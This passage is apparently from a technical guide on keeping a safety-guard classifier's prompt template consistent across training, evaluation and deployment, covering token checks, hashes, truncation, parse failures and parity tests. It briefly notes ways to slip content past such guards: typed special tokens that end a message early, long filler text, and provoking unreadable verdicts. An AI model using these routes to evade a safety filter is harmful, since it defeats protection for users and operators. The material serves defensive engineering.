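    return release.tokenizer.encode(text, add_start_token=False)

def training_example(messages, role, label):
    return render(messages, role), release.tokenizer.encode(label)

def classify(messages, role):
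    output = release.model.run(render(messages, role), release.decoding)
    return release.parse(output, release.threshold)
```

The training-data builder calls `training_example`, while the evaluation harness and the server both call `classify`. The tokenizer adds no start token because the template already contains one. The code tokenizes the label separately from the prompt. If it joined them as text first, the tokenizer could merge the end of the prompt with the start of the label, and the classifier would learn from a token that it never receives in deployment.

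Several libraries already work this way for general models. Thinking Machines, an AI company, uses one renderer for supervised training, reinforcement learning and deployment. Its reference page, *tinker_cookbook.renderers.Renderer*, documents a single class that builds both kinds of prompt and parses the answers. OpenAI provides one library that renders conversations in its harmony format and parses the tokens the model returns. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) covers several model families, and it handles the rendering so the server processes only token sequences. The library's page on PyPI, a repository of Python packages, attributes six faults in production to the server and the training software producing different prompts.

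Some guard developers package the framing with the model. Oblakov and colleagues publish an "inference contract" for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which specifies the prompt format, the IDs of the two verdict tokens and the decision rule. The chat template contains the full policy, so the calling software supplies only user and assistant messages. The template drops any system message, which protects the policy from accidental changes, but an operator who tries to change the policy that way will get no error when the change has no effect.

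WildGuard has its own instruction text instead of a chat template. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard*, the library must therefore pass the prompt to the model verbatim, with chat templating switched off. One of the library's backends rejects this setting, which is inconvenient but safer than silently adding a second template.

An operator who uses a packaged guard should have the shared function call the developer's template instead of a copy of it. But the function can't correct a wrong input. If the application passes "User" when the guard is supposed to classify a reply, all three stages will render the same wrong task.

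### Comparing tokens

A team can check the shared function, or pipelines that cannot share code, with a fixed set of conversations. The team stores the correct token sequence for each conversation and requires every pipeline to reproduce it. The set should include a request, a reply, an empty reply, a multi-turn conversation, a system message, text in another script and an input that is too long.

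Comparing tokens catches faults that a text comparison misses. Prime Intellect gives the example of a user who types a model's tool-call marker. Depending on how the software calls the tokenizer, the same characters can become either the real special token or several ordinary ones. If a typed end-of-turn marker became the real token in a guard's prompt, the user's message would appear to end early, and the guard could treat the rest of the message as part of the framing.

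*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automatic check used in training two language models. After every generation step, the software renders the conversation with the production template and requires the result to match the training text exactly. The report warns that even a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade the deployed model, but it gives no figure for the effect.

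The stored sequences must be specific to one model, because models in the same family can have different templates. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compared four sizes of one model family. With reasoning switched off, the template for the two larger sizes added an empty reasoning block to the answer cue, so the cue was 14 tokens long instead of 10. The researchers kept each model's own template and checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back.

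Some token differences are harmless. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to follow instructions can handle text split into unusual tokens. They could still do so when a plain question-and-answer format replaced the chat template in both training and testing, but removing the template altogether cut a spelling score for the model's output from 0.786 to 0.070. These results are for generated text, where a small change in probabilities may not matter. The same change can flip a guard's verdict if its score is near the threshold. A token difference is therefore a reason to stop and investigate, but it does not prove that the guard is less accurate.

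An operator who uses a hosted guard may not be able to see the prompt's tokens, but many services report how many there were, as do Mozilla.ai's wrappers for Llama Guard and WildGuard. If the count differs from the expected number, the prompts differ. For example, if a guard's policy alone takes several hundred tokens, a count of 30 would show that the template is missing. A matching count is much weaker evidence that the prompts are identical, because changing a word can leave the count the same.

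A team can also check its setup by reproducing a published result. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI tells developers to start with a quick test of tool calls, which should produce no invalid requests and a success rate above 90%. Because passing this test does not guarantee accuracy, OpenAI also tells them to run benchmarks and compare their scores with the published ones. For the same purpose, Oblakov's team provides short code that reproduces their guard's macro-F1 of 0.813 on the Aegis-2.0 test set. An operator who gets a much lower score on the same data has probably set up the guard incorrectly.

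### Template hashes and joint releases

The team can store a hash of the template and policy text with the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. When the server starts, it computes the hash of its own copy and does not run if the two hashes differ. This catches a policy edit on one server, a template change after release, and an upgrade that replaced the weights but not the prompt.

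A hash of the template would have missed the main fault in Kimi K2, the missing answer cue, because the template file was correct. To catch such faults, the server also has to send the fixed conversations through its normal request path and compare a hash of the resulting tokens with the stored one. HiveTraceGuard-Pro avoids this fault because its template always adds the cue. Oblakov's team confirmed that the prompt is identical whether the parameter is true, false or absent.

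Breck and colleagues advise against tests that compare a partly trained model with a saved one, partly because engineers end up updating the saved file without looking into why the test failed. The same can happen with a stored reference token sequence, although rendering is much more predictable than training. The test should therefore print the text around the first difference, and a second person should approve any new reference.

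The weights, template, decoding rule, parser and threshold should share one version number and be deployed together. The threshold suits the scores that one set of weights produces under one template, and the parser reads one answer format. If a team replaces the weights and template, finds a problem and restores only the old weights, those weights will run with the new template. Breck and colleagues recommend practising rollbacks before an emergency. Mozilla.ai's WildGuard wrapper accepts a custom prompt and a prompt version as settings, so a team that uses it has to record both.

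Hashes and joint releases take little effort, and the faults they catch do occur. The case for them is based on engineering reasoning, not on measured gains in accuracy.

### Inputs that are too long

Truncating a long prompt can delete the policy or the message to judge, so Oblakov and colleagues advise operators of HiveTraceGuard-Pro to keep both ends of the prompt and shorten the conversation in between.

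A team can test this with conversations just below, at and far above the limit. After the software shortens a conversation, the prompt must still contain all the tokens of the task line, the policy, the message to judge and the answer cue. If the message alone is too long, the software can split it and flag the whole message if the guard flags any piece. But this raises the false-positive rate. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of safe pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag 18.5% of safe messages split into four pieces. Splitting can also separate a harmful instruction from the context that makes it harmful, so the team has to include split messages in its evaluation.

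Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. Oblakov's team trained the guard on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens and checked that it could run on up to 40,960. In a single trial beyond that length, the guard classified a harmful request as safe when it came with about 80,000 tokens of filler.

### What to do without a verdict

In Mozilla.ai's library, the Llama Guard wrapper lets content pass when the guard's answer is unreadable, while the WildGuard wrapper blocks the content and records a parse failure if a required verdict is missing. A developer who replaces one guard with the other would change what happens to unreadable answers, perhaps without noticing.

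A parser also has to distinguish a field that is missing by design from one that is missing by mistake. NVIDIA's template instructs the guard to leave out the "Response Safety" field if the conversation contains no reply. If the application did submit a reply, a missing field is a parse failure. The WildGuard wrapper follows this rule by blocking a reply that has no readable verdict, even if the verdict on the request is readable.

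The number of mistakes each policy causes depends on which inputs produce unreadable answers. In Young's test, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B apparently gave no readable verdict on 37.6% of harmful prompts and 8.6% of harmless ones. Suppose the same rates apply to a service that receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful. A filter that passes every request it can't classify would let through about 376 harmful requests for this reason alone, while one that blocks them all would stop about 8,500 harmless requests. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer failures than Young's adversarial prompts, but an attacker who knows that the filter passes requests it can't classify has a reason to provoke unreadable answers.

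The team can avoid this choice for some inputs by sending them to a second guard or a human reviewer. Running the same guard again will normally give the same answer if it uses greedy decoding. If the software reads the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" instead of generated text, it should also record their sum and treat a low value as a parse failure. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's most probable token was "safe" or "unsafe" on all 2,777 Aegis-2.0 inputs, so reading the probabilities gave the same verdicts as reading the generated text for this guard.

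Teams should count parse failures separately for requests and replies, and for each release. A rise after an update suggests a fault in the prompt or the parser. Teams also need to decide separately whether to pass or block content during an outage, when the guard returns nothing. Passing it leaves the application unprotected, and blocking it stops the whole service.

### A parity test on fixed items

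Token checks show whether the prompt changed. To find out whether the change affects verdicts, a team can run a parity test, which uses the same items under both framings and keeps the weights, decoding rule, parser and threshold the same. The table shows a made-up result for 2,000 items.

| | New framing: unsafe | New framing: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old framing: unsafe | 900 | 40 |
| Old framing: safe | 12 | 1,048 |

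The guard changed its verdict on 52 items, or 2.6%. McNemar's test uses only these items and asks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. With b changes from unsafe to safe and c changes the other way, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 15.1.

If both directions were equally likely, a value this large would occur about once in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001). The new framing has therefore made the guard more lenient on items like these.

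The team also has to look at the total number of changes. If 26 verdicts had changed in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though 52 verdicts had changed. Comparing average scores can also hide such changes. Oblakov's team ran the same weights on 6,355 modified requests in two evaluation programs and got F1 scores of 0.853 and 0.852. But one program recorded 475 false alarms and 354 misses, while the other recorded 500 and 339, so at least 40 verdicts must have differed.

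Before attributing changed results to a new framing, the team should run the classifier twice with the old framing and compare the results. Google recommends comparing a model with itself because the difference should ideally be zero. If two identical runs differ on five items, then eight changed items under the new framing are weak evidence that the framing had an effect.

If none of the 2,000 verdicts in the test changes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of changes is still 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or about 0.15%. At that bound, up to 1,500 verdicts a day could change on a service that checks a million messages daily.

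This bound applies only to the kind of content in the sample. A random sample of 2,000 requests from a service where 1% are harmful would contain only about 20 harmful ones, and finding no changes among 20 items is compatible with a change rate of up to 14%. The team should therefore test harmful and harmless items separately. With 1,000 of each, finding no changes would put the upper bound for each group at about 0.3%.

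Comparing scores can reveal a problem before any verdict changes. If most scores are far from the threshold, a small common shift will change few verdicts, but it can move scores closer to the threshold, so that another shift changes more verdicts. The team should compare each item's scores under the two framings and record the average difference and its spread. A large average difference with a small spread suggests a common shift, while a large spread means that the framing affects items differently.

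Without correct labels, a parity test cannot show which framing is better. Suppose that half of the 2,000 items are harmful. If 30 of the 40 newly passed items and four of the 12 newly flagged items are harmful, recall has fallen by 2.6 points and the false-positive rate has barely improved. If only four of the newly passed items and ten of the newly flagged items are harmful, recall has risen slightly and the false-positive rate has fallen by 3.4 points. McNemar's statistic is 15.1 in both cases.

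Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each of ten updates lowers recall by 0.3 points, each may pass a comparison with the previous version, but the guard's recall will have fallen by three points in total. Google's *Production ML systems* therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and a fixed quality threshold.

### When the prompt has to change

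Some changes are unavoidable, such as a new legal category, a new answer format or a correction to the template. How the team should respond depends on the test results.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Tokens differ, but nobody intended a change | Find and fix the fault, and leave the threshold alone |
| Verdicts and scores agree within the limits the team set beforehand | Release the new framing with the old threshold |
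| Scores shift together, and ROC-AUC stays the same | Choose a new threshold on labelled data, then check it on different data |
| ROC-AUC or recall at the permitted false-positive rate falls | Try another wording, and retrain if that fails |
| Parse failures rise | Check the answer cue, format and parser, and retrain if the guard still does not give valid answers |
| The policy has changed | Relabel the affected items and evaluate again, then retrain if the guard does not follow the new rule |

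Choosing a new threshold is the easiest fix, but it can restore the old operating point only if the classifier still ranks examples in the same order. The benefit can also vary. Oblakov and colleagues found that the best common threshold improved average macro-F1 across their three development sets by less than 0.001, while a different threshold improved macro-F1 on the Russian replies alone by 0.061. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same data.

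Changing the policy requires the most work, because it makes some of the old labels wrong. The team should relabel the affected items, then check that verdicts change on those items and stay the same on the others. Oblakov and colleagues warn that their guard needs fresh validation after a policy change and may need retraining.

Retraining produces new weights, so the team also has to choose a new threshold and rerun the whole evaluation. The team must generate the training examples with the new version of the shared function, or it will recreate the mismatch it is trying to remove.

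Once the new release passes, the team can run it on a small share of live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. People can then label the items on which the two differ. Breck and colleagues found that many teams at Google released new models to a small share of traffic first. They warn that this finds problems long after the engineering decisions that caused them, so it should not replace earlier tests.

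### What a fixed template costs

Strict control of the prompt slows down policy changes. An operator who could otherwise add a sentence about a new scam within minutes must first get new labels, run a parity test and perhaps set a new threshold. In an emergency, the operator may reasonably add the sentence first and test it afterwards, as long as the old release is ready to restore. A separate filter for the new scam would leave the guard's prompt unchanged, but the operator would have to test and maintain another classifier.

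A shared rendering function also needs maintenance. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* notes that a library with hand-written renderers needs new code for every model and more work whenever a developer changes a template. This is a small burden for a team that runs one guard, but a team that compares 35, as Oblakov's did, has to maintain 35 adapters.

A prompt can be the same in training, evaluation and deployment and still be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a compact tool format that left out the field names of a shared definition. The model sometimes supplied "date_of_birth" when an airline booking tool required "dob", which caused errors and retries. A guard's template could omit part of a policy in the same way, and every hash and token test would still pass. Breck and colleagues similarly point out that a bug in input code is almost impossible to detect once it affects both the training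 and the test data. Someone therefore has to read the rendered prompt and compare it with the intended policy.

A fixed template can also preserve a mediocre wording. None of the five guards in Young's experiment did best with its native template, although most of the differences were small. A team can reduce this risk by comparing several wordings on labelled data before it trains the guard.

A team can also train on several formats and choose one afterwards. The developers of K2-Horizon trained their model on nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools. They then chose Markdown for the tool descriptions in deployment because it used about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON. The team still has to evaluate the model with the format it deploys. Evidence is mixed on whether training on several formats makes a guard's verdicts more stable, so the team still needs the parity test.
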